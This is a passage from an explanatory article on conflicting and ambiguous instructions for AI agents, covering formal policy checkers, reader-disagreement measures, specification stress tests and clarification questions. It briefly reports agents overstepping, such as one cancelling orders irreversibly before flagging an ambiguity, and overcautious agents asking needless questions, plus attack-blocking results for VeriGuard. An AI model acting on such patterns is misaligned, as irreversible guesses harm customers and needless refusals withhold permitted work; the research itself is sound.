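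An agent can use a warning of this kind to decide what to do, because the system prompt outranks the user. R1 and R2 have the same rank, so a warning would only alert the agent that it has to choose between them. Claude Code recognized the conflict in nearly every run and still built on the outdated convention. For conflicts like these, the warning should go to the author before deployment. The shop's manager can then decide whether small refunds need confirmation and edit the instructions once for all later customers.

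Warning the user makes sense when the user wrote the conflicting text, as in ConInstruct, or can change it. A developer who runs Claude Code can usually correct CLAUDE.md, so a note in the final reply is useful, although it arrives only after the agent has written the code. The shop's customer can't edit the refund rules and has an obvious interest in which one applies. If an agent finds such a conflict while serving a customer, the harness should report it to whoever maintains the instruction file, so that the next customer doesn't run into it too.

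## Can a policy document be translated into logic and checked?

A policy document can be translated into logic and checked if its rules state clear conditions and actions. Once someone has written the rules as formulas, a program called a solver can prove that they conflict in a given situation, even when the conflict involves many rules. But the proof applies to the formulas, and a formula can misstate the sentence it came from.

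### From sentences to formulas

The translator, who may be a person or a language model, first splits the document into single rules. The next step is to choose variables for the facts and actions that the rules mention. R1 (always get confirmation before a refund) and R2 (refund eligible orders under £50 without asking anything) need four:

- `eligible`: whether the order qualifies for a refund
- `amount`: the value of the order in pounds
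- `pay`: whether the agent pays the refund
- `confirm`: whether the agent gets the customer's confirmation first

The translator then writes each rule as a formula, in which the arrow means "if … then":

```
R1:  pay → confirm
R2:  (eligible and amount < 50) → (pay and not confirm)
```

R2 ends in "not confirm" because an agent that asks nothing can't get a confirmation.

A solver searches for values of the variables that make every formula true. If such values exist, the formulas are *satisfiable*, and the solver can print an example. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the formulas are *unsatisfiable*.

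R1 and R2 are satisfiable together if no other constraints are added. The solver might return an ineligible £80 order with no refund and no confirmation. R1 holds because the agent pays nothing, and R2 holds because its condition is false. The two formulas don't require an eligible order under £50 to exist.

Now add two facts, `eligible` is true and `amount` is 49:

1. R2's condition is true, so `pay` must be true and `confirm` must be false.
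2. Because `pay` is true, R1 requires `confirm` to be true.
3. `confirm` can't be both true and false, so the formulas are unsatisfiable.

### Testing situations that can arise

A checker needs to test whether the rules can hold together in each situation that can arise. Testing only whether they can all hold together in at least one situation would have missed the conflict in the shop's file. Instead of trying every price, the checker can add R2's condition, "eligible and amount < 50", and leave the exact amount open. The result is still unsatisfiable, which proves that the two rules conflict on every such order.

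Before warning about a conflict, the checker should test whether the situation that causes it is possible given known facts about the business. If the shop sells nothing under £50, someone can add "amount ≥ 50" as a fact. A conflict that arises only below £50 is then impossible, so the checker doesn't need to issue a warning.

The translation also has to include facts that people take for granted. In the earlier example of three rules that conflict only when combined, one requires same-day refunds, another requires a manager's approval before each refund, and the third allows approvals only on Mondays. If a customer requests a refund on Tuesday, a solver may report that all three rules can hold because the manager could have approved it on Monday, before the customer asked for it. The solver finds the conflict only after someone adds the fact that approval can't come before the request.

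### Exceptions and gaps

The manager's exception for small orders changes R1 to:

```
R1:  (pay and not (eligible and amount < 50)) → confirm
```

The solver now finds a solution in which the agent pays a refund on an eligible £49 order without confirmation, but R1 still requires confirmation before any refund on an £80 order.

A solver can also find gaps, where the rules don't settle what to do. For example, the rules neither require nor forbid a refund for an ineligible £30 order, because they are satisfiable if `pay` is true and the agent gets confirmation, and also if `pay` is false. A person would probably infer from R2 that ineligible orders get no refund, but the formula doesn't include that inference. The rules also don't settle whether to refund an eligible £80 order, since R1 only requires confirmation if the agent pays.

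The author has to choose which outcomes the rules should settle. Otherwise the checker would report endless gaps. For example, it would report that the shop's rules don't settle whether the agent should thank the customer.

Translation can hide other defects. The solver treats `eligible` as a yes-or-no value, so it runs the same whether or not anyone has defined the term. For R3, the translator must decide whether "clean up" means delete or archive, and either choice produces a precise formula that no longer shows the ambiguity.

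### Must, may and must not

The proof that R1 and R2 conflict depends on reading "without asking anything" as a prohibition. The phrase could instead permit the agent to skip the question. In that case, R2 requires only the payment, and an agent that asks about a £49 order and then pays breaks neither rule.

An agent can't obey both an obligation to do something and a prohibition on doing it. If a policy both permits and prohibits an action, the agent can comply by not doing it, but the two rules still contradict each other. In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions, permission to do something means there is no duty to refrain from it, and a prohibition is a duty to refrain.

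A checker therefore has to test permissions separately. It assumes that the agent uses the permission and tests whether the other rules allow that. If the agent pays £49 without confirmation, that breaks the original R1, so R2's permission is useless. The same test would catch the problem with the manager's other possible repair, "If these rules conflict, follow R1".

### Contradictions in privacy policies

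Researchers looked for such conflicts well before language models could translate whole documents into logic. *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) searched the privacy policies of 11,430 Android apps for contradictory statements about whether a company may collect or share the same data.

Their tool used grammatical patterns to reduce a sentence to four parts. "We share personal information with advertisers", for example, becomes (we, share, personal information, advertisers). It also used phrases like "demographic information, such as your age and gender" to learn which terms include others, so it could compare statements at different levels of detail. One recipe app's policy stated that the company did not collect personally identifiable information, but later stated that it might collect the user's email address.

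PolicyLint compared positive statements with negative ones. The company or other recipient in the positive statement could be the same as in the negative one, narrower or broader. The same three options applied to the data, which gives nine types of pair. Andow and colleagues called five of them logical contradictions. The other four can be consistent, as when a policy says that a company collects personal information but not names. The tool never compared two statements from the same sentence, to avoid mistaking an exception for a contradiction.

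It found logical contradictions in 14.2% of the policies. The researchers checked 510 of the contradictions by hand and judged 496 to be real, a precision of 97.3%. But they chose which categories to check and did not measure recall. They also emailed the companies. Of the 11 that replied, three corrected their policies, and one argued that an email address is personal only if it contains something like a name.

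The four-part form is too simple for most instructions to agents because it leaves out conditions and purposes. PolicyLint reduced "We will not collect your personal information without your consent" to a statement that the company collects personal information. R1 and R2 conflict only under certain conditions, so they need a translation that includes those conditions.

### A commercial policy checker

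Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates policy documents into logic. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts variables and if-then rules from it. It mainly checks a chatbot's answers against those rules. Language models translate the question and answer into values of the variables, and a solver tests whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or could be true or false depending on unstated facts.

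The service also checks the policy itself. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example much like R1 and R2. One rule makes full-time employees eligible for leave, and another makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. The rules conflict only when both apply, as they do for a full-time employee with three months' service. A quality report flags such conflicts automatically.

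AWS recommends merging the two rules into one that makes full-time employees eligible after more than six months. This removes the contradiction but creates a gap, because no rule now makes the three-month employee ineligible. Keeping the second rule and adding the six-month condition to the first would be safer. The quality report might not show the gap, since the problems it lists include conflicting rules and unused variables but not gaps.

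A favourable result covers only what the policy's variables can express. In AWS's example, the service might approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service lists the parts of a text it couldn't translate, and AWS advises customers to treat them as a warning.

AWS has advertised accuracy of up to 99%, but its explanation of how the service works gives no test results and says that translation "may contain errors". A customer therefore has little basis for estimating how often the service would mistranslate a refund policy.

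### Turning instructions into programs

Some newer systems translate instructions into programs that check an agent's actions. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) does this for AGENTS.md files. A language model rewrites each instruction to make sense without the headings above it, and a coding agent writes a check for it. Some checks block forbidden commands before they run, and others examine the code or the links between its modules. For rules that need judgement, a model reviews the change and issues a warning.

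ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three other package installers throughout the project. Developers can read the resulting check and discover that their instruction was too vague. But ContextCov doesn't compare rules with each other, so if another section said "Use npm", the two checks together could block every installer.

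Sharma tested the system on 12 Python projects, using instruction files that a model had generated from their existing documentation and settings. The system produced 788 checks, which flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. Human reviewers examined 384 of these and judged 82.8% to be correct.

On 300 programming tasks, 88.3% of the agent's final changes passed ContextCov's checks when the agent received feedback from them, compared with 67.0% when it had only the instruction file. This comparison favours ContextCov because the agent was scored on the same checks that had guided it. The paper reports 50.3% with feedback from a reviewing model instead, but that figure is doubtful because the paper gives identical counts for the reviewing model's own verdicts on those changes. The projects' tests are a fairer measure because they check whether the code works, and the success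 rate on them rose from 53.0% with the instruction file alone to 57.3% with ContextCov.

VeriGuard is closer to a linter because it looks for ambiguities before it checks anything else. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start with a safety request in ordinary language. A language model writes a Python function that allows or blocks an agent's actions, along with a list of conditions that the function must meet. The process then has three stages:

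1. A model lists ambiguities, hidden assumptions and logical errors for the user to resolve. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading.
2. Automatically generated tests look for mistakes in the function.
3. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions.

Given R1 and R2, the first stage should produce a question about whether small refunds need confirmation. If nobody is there to answer, VeriGuard selects an answer for the shop, and the later proof shows only that the function implements that answer.

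The experiments measured how well VeriGuard blocked harmful or forbidden actions, not how many ambiguities it found. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, four kinds of attack succeeded 51.9% of the time on average without a defence and never with VeriGuard. A model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but agents completed 40.2% of their tasks with it and 63.3% with VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, attacks had stopped succeeding before they reached the proof stage, so the results don't show how much the proof contributed.

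### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Every system in this section depends on its translation. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar workflow for computer programs but avoids calling the whole process formal verification, because some of its translations are not formally checked.

A mistranslation can cause a false alarm or hide a real conflict. A false alarm is easier to deal with because the solver can give the author an example, such as the £49 order, to compare with the original text. If a conflict is hidden, the checker reports no conflicts, just as it would for a sound policy, so the author has nothing to examine.

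Small language models make many errors when translating difficult sentences into logic. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) had three models from 2024 translate long, deliberately challenging sentences. Of 3,000 translations, 23.1% matched the reference formula and 42.9% were malformed, which a program can detect easily. The remaining third were well-formed but differed in meaning from the reference, though a few of these may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. On three easier sets of sentences, the models translated 66% to 74% correctly.

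Larger models probably do much better, but they don't remove the problem. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) translated task descriptions into a language used by automatic planners. A translation could be legal and have a solution but still give the wrong goal or starting position. In the main experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, translations often passed the automatic checks but matched the reference answers less consistently. Tests with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

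Translation accuracy also depends heavily on how clear the original text is. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into a logic that can express the order of events, such as getting confirmation before paying. Its developers removed 48.43% of the examples in existing test sets because of ambiguity or inconsistency. On the two strictest sets that remained, the system got 96.4% and 100% right. Translating clear sentences is therefore much less of a problem, but a linter most needs to catch the kind of sentences that were removed.

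### Checking the translation

One way to catch errors is to translate the formula back into English and then into logic again, and check whether the result is the same. A wrong formula can pass this test, because an accurate English description of it translates back into the same wrong formula. Another way is to ask a model whether the formula matches the sentence. Clark and Katz tested both methods, along with their own tool, on 2,000 difficult pairs of sentences and formulas, half of them wrong.

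| Method | Correct formulas accepted (%) | Wrong formulas rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model as judge | 98.8 | 49.9 |
| Majority vote of three models | 99.9 | 26.8 |
| Translating back and forth | 0.9 | 98.8 |
| FOL-Proof | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The best judge missed half of the errors, and the majority vote missed more. Translating back and forth rejected almost everything in this set, but it accepted 78% of the wrong formulas in an easier set. These tests used the same small models, so a current large model might judge much better.

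FOL-Proof checks a sentence's translation into logic without relying on a model's verdict. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible meanings of the sentence, then a solver to test whether the formula is equivalent to one of them. If it can't complete the analysis, it gives no verdict. When Clark and Katz used it to screen translations for three sets of reasoning problems, every answer it let through was correct, but it left 30% to 75% of the questions unanswered.

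The tool accepts any meaning that the grammar allows, including some that people rarely intend. Clark and Katz found a pattern in its errors that could lead it to accept "no refunds need approval" as a translation of "some refunds do not need approval". Its logic also has no arithmetic, so it couldn't compare a £49 order with a £50 limit.

AWS has several models translate the same text into logic and measures how many agree. If too few do, the service reports the text as ambiguous and can show a case where the translations give different results. For example, one model might record two years' service as 24 months and another as 2. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share the same misreading, and AWS gives no figures on how often that happens.

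A person therefore still has to compare the translation with what the author meant. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's proofs are sound only if the user has checked the conditions. AWS makes this comparison easier by linking each extracted rule to the sentences that support it, so a manager can review the policy without reading formulas.

Test cases are another safeguard. The manager can write down a situation and the expected decision, then rerun the test after every change to the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that automatically changes a policy until it passes such tests. The resulting policy is only as good as the tests, but a solver can suggest cases at the edges of the rules, such as orders of £49 and exactly £50. The manager can decide whether each one needs the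 customer's confirmation without knowing any logic.

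## Can disagreement between readers expose an unclear rule?

Disagreement can often expose an unclear rule, but it is only a reason to reread the rule, because readers can also disagree about a clear one. The check gives the same rule and case to several models, or to one model many times, and compares the verdicts. Nobody has to translate the rule into logic first, so the check also works on sentences like R3, "Clean up old accounts every Friday". It can miss an unclear rule if all the readers misread it in the same way.

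### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose ten readers explain what "old accounts" means in R3. Five think it means accounts with no order in the past year, three think it means accounts opened more than five years ago, and two think it means accounts that customers have closed. *Entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread. If *p* is the share of readers who give a particular answer, entropy is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over all the answers:

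−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits.

If all ten readers agreed, entropy would be zero. An even split among three readings would give the maximum, 1.58 bits.

Someone has to decide which free-form answers mean the same thing, so most systems ask for a yes or no about a specific case. If a customer joined eight years ago and ordered last week, three of the ten readers would say that R3 covers the account and seven would say that it doesn't, for an entropy of 0.88 bits out of a possible 1. If the customer joined eight years ago, last ordered two years ago and has closed the account, all ten would say yes and the entropy would be zero, although they still have three different rules in mind. The check therefore depends on finding cases where the different interpretations lead to different answers.

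In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) give a model two versions of a policy and ask it to write cases that comply with one and break the other. Simulated readers with different roles, such as a university administrator and a student activist, then judge separately whether a policy permits each case and whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers no to both questions is unsure what the policy implies. The ambiguity score includes both this uncertainty and disagreement between readers who are sure of opposite answers, but the two can also be reported separately.

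The researchers compared these scores with the judgements of 30 people for each of 20 university policies on speech. The correlation was moderate, at 0.48. It was much weaker when a model rated how ambiguous each policy was without considering any cases. However, the people came equally from the American left, right and centre, and the simulated readers had political concerns too. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about what a campus should allow rather than what the policy meant.

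Direct ratings may work better with a scoring guide written for the purpose. Dong and colleagues cite a study that offers rare evidence from real disputes. It examined prediction markets, where people bet on future events under written rules. When a model scored the contracts for clarity, a disputed contract scored worse than an undisputed one about 75% of the time.

### Stress-testing a behaviour specification

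Developers' behaviour specifications suit this method because they are long and have to cover almost any request. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated requests in which two worthwhile aims conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and three models turned the pairs into requests. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Adding variants of each request that favoured one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

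Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. Among about 300,000 sufficiently varied requests, more than 70,000 produced wide differences across most of the models.

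This result alone is weak evidence about any specification, because the models were answering from their training and came from four companies with different aims. The researchers therefore looked more closely at five OpenAI models, which share OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Three models, each given the full document, judged the replies. One of these judges, o3, was also among the five models tested. A reply failed if most of the judges found that it broke the specification or couldn't tell whether it did.

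| Requests (1,000 in each sample) | All five replies passed (%) | All five replies failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3 | 3.6 |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9 | 5.1 |

If five quite different replies all fail, the specification may be at fault, since perhaps no reply could have passed. Such failures were 4.6 times as common when the OpenAI models disagreed, and Zhang and colleagues found real contradictions among the examples they read. But when the models disagreed, at least one reply still passed in about 95% of cases. A developer who used disagreement to find impossible requests would have to look through roughly 20 requests to find one where every reply failed, and some of those failures might come from a fault in the models' training instead.

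Disagreement is harder to interpret when the five replies differ widely but all pass. In one example, every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The researchers think the specification should have enough detail to tell the better replies from the worse. OpenAI might reasonably prefer to leave that choice to the model.

Disagreement among the judges is a more direct test of the specification, because all three read the same specification and reply. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of replies. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed reply gave a parent a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 approved it because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established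 theories isn't factual. The specification could settle this with a sentence about omissions. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such disputes to improve the specification, but they didn't test any rewritten rules.

### Rewriting rules until readers agree

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Princeton University tested two remedies for unclear rules, both based on American law, on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. One was to rewrite the rules more precisely, as government agencies do when they turn the vague statutes that legislatures often pass into regulations. The other was to follow conventions for interpreting the text, as judges do when they keep to its literal words or look to its purpose.

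The researchers first had five open-weight models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then tested 12 legal conventions for interpretation on the five most disputed rules, telling all the models to apply the same convention each time. This usually reduced disagreement, but no convention worked for every rule. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", only one of the 12 helped on balance.

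In the rewriting experiment, one model played 12 readers, each following a different convention. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules that divided these readers most. The table gives the average entropy (1 is an even split) on 5,000 conversations that the rewriting model hadn't seen.

| Original rule, shortened | Rewritten rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
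| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
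| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drop is large, but the first three rules also became weaker, because the originals require the reply to do something and the rewritten ones only forbid something. Readers may well disagree about whether a pancake recipe opposes torture, but they will all agree that it doesn't condone torture. (The paper's discussion of the torture rule describes this change backwards.) Entropy also doesn't depend on which verdict the readers agreed on, so a rule that every reply breaks would score as well as one that every reply obeys.

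One of the researchers' methods went badly wrong when it turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the method failed when seven people checked the rewritten rules for changes in meaning. A second method, which penalized large edits, did much better and produced the rules in the table.

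A tool that rewrote rules only to increase agreement between readers could turn R3 into "Delete every account that is more than a year old." All ten readers would interpret it the same way, but the shop would lose its most loyal customers. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a rewritten rule will match the author's intent.

### Showing the disputed cases to people

A tool can show the cases to the people who decide what the rule should mean, instead of rewriting it. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for communities on the chat platform Discord, whose members write prompts for a shared bot. One group's bot posted a joke picture "whenever someone says anything questionable or suspicious". Members could accept that wording and still have different remarks in mind.

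Botender uses a model to pick out an ambiguous phrase in a chatbot's prompt and write a message that tests it. The bot answers, and the model keeps the case only if the answer exposes the problem. The model also looks for wording that is too narrow and for unwanted effects on the community. Community members then vote on whether the bot's answer was good. A split vote means they want different things from the bot, and they can discuss the disagreement before the prompt takes effect.

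The researchers asked 90 people to compare Botender's cases with ordinary test cases for the same prompts. Most chose Botender's set as revealing more problems. Participants also rated its cases as more likely to make people disagree about the bot's answers, with an average of 3.9 against 3.2 for the ordinary cases.

In a five-day trial of Botender, 31 members of six communities saved 800 cases, 95% of which the software had generated. Participants said 59% of their edits responded to a particular case. The software encouraged this by requiring members to vote on at least one case before saving an edit. The trial didn't measure whether the edited prompts were clearer or the bots behaved better.

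### Asking a model to list the ambiguities

It would be simpler to ask a model which phrases are unclear. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) applies this method to instructions for analysing particle collider data. Before another model writes any code, the checking model lists up to three ambiguous phrases, with two possible readings of each, so the physicist can choose between them. For example, "exactly one lepton" could mean counting electrons and muons together or separately.

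In the first test, six models read one set of instructions ten times each and produced 172 reports. The researchers judged 38 of them useful. Model size mattered a great deal, since 17 of the 30 reports from Qwen2.5-72B were useful but only one of the 29 from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was. In a later test on seven sets of instructions, Qwen3-32B produced 208 reports. Only 47 identified choices the instructions left open, a precision of 23%. Another 143 raised questions the instructions had already answered, so a physicist would soon stop reading the reports.

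Clearer instructions did help, however. When Qwen3-32B worked from the original instructions for one analysis, all ten of the programs it wrote contained at least one of three known errors. After the researchers clarified the instructions, none of the ten new programs contained any of these errors. But when a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, used the clarified version, all ten of its programs applied a wrong limit to muons, an error it had not made with the original. An author who clarifies an ambiguous instruction should therefore test the new version with the model that will follow it.

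### Disagreement about a clear rule

Readers may disagree because one of them is careless, less capable or committed to different values. One of the Princeton rules, which required replies to recognize a right to equality and protection against discrimination, shows how hard it is to separate these causes from unclear text. The five models failed to agree on it in more than 85% of conversations. Yet the rule was among the five most stable of the 56 when one model read it under the 12 legal conventions. Perhaps each model has its own fixed view on whether a reply that never mentions equality breaks the rule. That could be a real ambiguity that testing one model can't reveal, or just a difference between models.

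*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) proposes a way to tell ambiguous texts from unreliable readers. On this view, readers of an ambiguous text should share the same uncertainty. If they confidently contradict one another, or if one model reverses its answer when the researcher rephrases the question without changing its meaning, the readers are unreliable. The rephrasing test is useful, but confidence is a poor guide, because readers can also confidently contradict one another when the rule is unclear. With R3, one employee of the shop may be certain that "old" refers to the last order and another that it refers to the joining date, because neither has thought of the other reading.

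The readers' explanations are probably better evidence of an unclear rule than their disagreement alone. If two readers take the same word in different senses, the author should clarify it, but if one of them overlooked a sentence, the text may be fine. Zhang and colleagues read their judges' explanations and concluded that most disputes came from different interpretations rather than oversight.

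### Agreement on the same mistake

The collider study includes a fault that agreement would hide. The original instructions asked for a plot of a particle's mass between two values. Nine of the ten programs written by Qwen3-14B also discarded every collision outside that range, which nobody had requested. All ten programs written by the larger model did so, and a unanimous result has zero entropy. These runs used a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the ten programs were close to repeats of a single reading.

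Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several as readers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors. If strong readers replace weak ones, a larger share of the remaining mistakes may therefore be unanimous.

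Models may also agree on a literal reading because none of them has information about an unwritten convention. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists this as one possible reason why models from different vendors made the same errors when applying written scoring rules. At the shop, staff might never delete an account with an unpaid bill. If R3 leaves out this convention, ten models could all decide to delete such an account.

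Changing the form of the task can reveal ambiguity that readers miss when they agree. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had a model translate a programming exercise into two formal languages. Translations into the same language mostly agreed, but comparing the two languages revealed a second plausible reading of how to treat an empty word. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), repeated translations into logic were enough to flag 12 of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. One problem was that the thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" both seemed to cover a flow of exactly 200.

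### When the author wants the rule to be vague

Some rules are deliberately open to interpretation. The 2023 constitution in the Princeton experiment was a list of short principles, but the one Anthropic published in January 2026 mainly explains the company's reasons and keeps few firm rules, which leaves Claude to use judgement in situations the writers didn't foresee. Two careful readers could apply the same reasons to a hard case and reach different conclusions. An entropy score would correctly measure their disagreement, but rewriting the document until they agreed would remove the room for judgement it is meant to leave.

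He et al. accept that broad standards can adapt better than rigid rules. But they argue that vague standards are tolerable in law because courts publish their interpretations and higher courts correct them. AI training has no comparable safeguards, so vagueness is riskier there. By the same reasoning, the shop can leave "Be friendly" vague, because a badly judged greeting does little harm and the manager can correct it later. R3 needs to be more precise, because nobody reviews the agent's reading of "old" before the accounts are gone.

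Vague wording may not help people with different views accept the same rule. Dong and colleagues studied four online consultations about ride-hailing and climate policy and found that more ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. In a separate experiment with British participants, more ambiguous statements received fewer strong endorsements and won over few opponents. This evidence comes from public debates, not instructions for agents.

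A checker can't tell whether an author left a rule vague on purpose, but it can show the author a case on which readers disagree and the outcome of each reading. If the author would accept every outcome, the rule can stay. The shop's manager would presumably not accept deleting the account of a customer who joined eight years ago and placed an order last week.

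## When should an agent ask before it starts?

An agent should ask when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to outweigh the disruption of asking. It should usually look at the relevant files and records first, because many gaps aren't apparent from the instruction alone, but it should ask before the first action it can't undo. In tests, agents often ask too few questions, ask too late or ask about the wrong thing, though training helps.

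### What a question is worth

Suppose a customer with two recent orders writes to the online shop, "Please cancel my order." The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the customer means the newer order and a 30% chance that they mean the older one. Cancelling the right order scores +10. Cancelling the wrong one scores −20, because the shop immediately sells the items to someone else. If the agent cancels the newer order without asking, the expected result is

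0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Doing nothing scores 0 and cancelling the older order has an expected result of −11, so 1 is the best the agent can expect. If it asks and gets a correct answer, the result is 10. The question is therefore worth 9. Decision theorists developed this measure, the *value of information*, in the 1960s:

value of a question = expected result with the answer − best expected result without it.

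If this value is greater than the penalty for interrupting the customer, the agent should ask. With a penalty of 5 points, for example, it should ask.

Now suppose the shop can restore a cancelled order with one click, so a mistake loses only 2 points. Guessing has an expected result of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, and the question is worth 3.6. The agent should go ahead without asking, even though it is as unsure as before. Under a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure", it would ask in both cases.

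A question is worth less when the answer may be wrong. If the customer gives the wrong order number one time in ten, the expected result after asking in the first case falls from 10 to 7, and the question is worth 6.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and proposes a few multiple-choice questions. For each question, it considers each possible answer, updates its probabilities and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking, then repeats the process. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, so the same amount of doubt justified more questions about the disease. In 18 of 20 conditions,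 the procedure matched or beat the best alternative, even when the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand.

The calculation is only as accurate as the model's probabilities. If the agent is wrongly certain that the customer means the newer order, it will calculate that asking has no value.

### When the agent can't undo a mistake

A mistake usually does more harm when the action is irreversible, and the agent also loses the chance to correct it. If the agent can restore a cancelled order, acting can reveal a misunderstanding just as a question would, because the customer sees the wrong cancellation and complains. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly points out that a user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas an agent's action changes something outside the conversation.

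In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, a system that compares asking first with acting and accepting a correction afterwards. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. Letting the user correct wrong answers reduced both the number of questions REVOIR asked and the total number of clarifications it needed, including corrections. Both numbers rose for every other method in that comparison.

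REVOIR also planned household cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Extra reasoning alone didn't have this effect. In the factual test, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it used the extra effort to compose an answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

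When a mistake would be disastrous, the agent shouldn't guess. If cancelling the wrong order lost 1,000 points, guessing would lose 293 points on average, so doing nothing would be better. Asking would be worth 10 points, the full benefit of cancelling the right order. R3, "Clean up old accounts every Friday", carries this kind of risk. The agent should ask what it means or leave the accounts alone, and if nobody is there to answer on Friday, it should wait. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) recommends that harnesses require confirmation for irreversible or far-reaching actions, so that caution doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

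Existing agents can ask too little or too much. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes agents whose instruction turned out to match more than one record. In one condition, when Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, it mentioned the other match in 63% of runs, but only after it had made an irreversible cancellation. Mistral Large 3, by contrast, acted on only 8% of clear instructions and asked needless questions instead.

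### From ambiguous facts to long tasks

Early research on clarification mostly concerned searches and factual questions. In 2018, Rao and Daumé used the value of information to rank clarification questions. Two datasets from 2020, AmbigQA and ClariQ, tested whether systems could handle requests with more than one meaning. For example, the answer to a question about a film's release date may depend on the country. Such a request usually has one gap, visible in the question, and a wrong guess does little harm.

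Researchers then turned to code. HumanEvalComm altered short programming problems to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. ClarifyGPT, from 2024, wrote several programs for the same request and asked about points on which they behaved differently. This was an early use of disagreement between programs to find unclear instructions. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) describes how later work moved to bug reports in existing projects and then to whole new projects, where a missing requirement can affect the entire design.

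A long task may contain many gaps, and the agent may discover them at different times. It therefore has to decide which ones justify an interruption and how long it can wait before asking.

### Which gaps need a question?

Pu and colleagues built LHAW, published in February 2026, to answer the first of these questions by experiment. It removes information from complete tasks in four steps:

1. A language model splits the task into separate pieces of information. It labels each one as part of the goal, a constraint, an input (such as which file to use) or context.
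2. The model scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and again for how easily an agent could guess it. A piece's priority is damage × (1 − guessability).
3. The model deletes one or two pieces and adjusts the sentence so that it still reads naturally.
4. Agents attempt the shortened task several times, and their results determine the type of gap.

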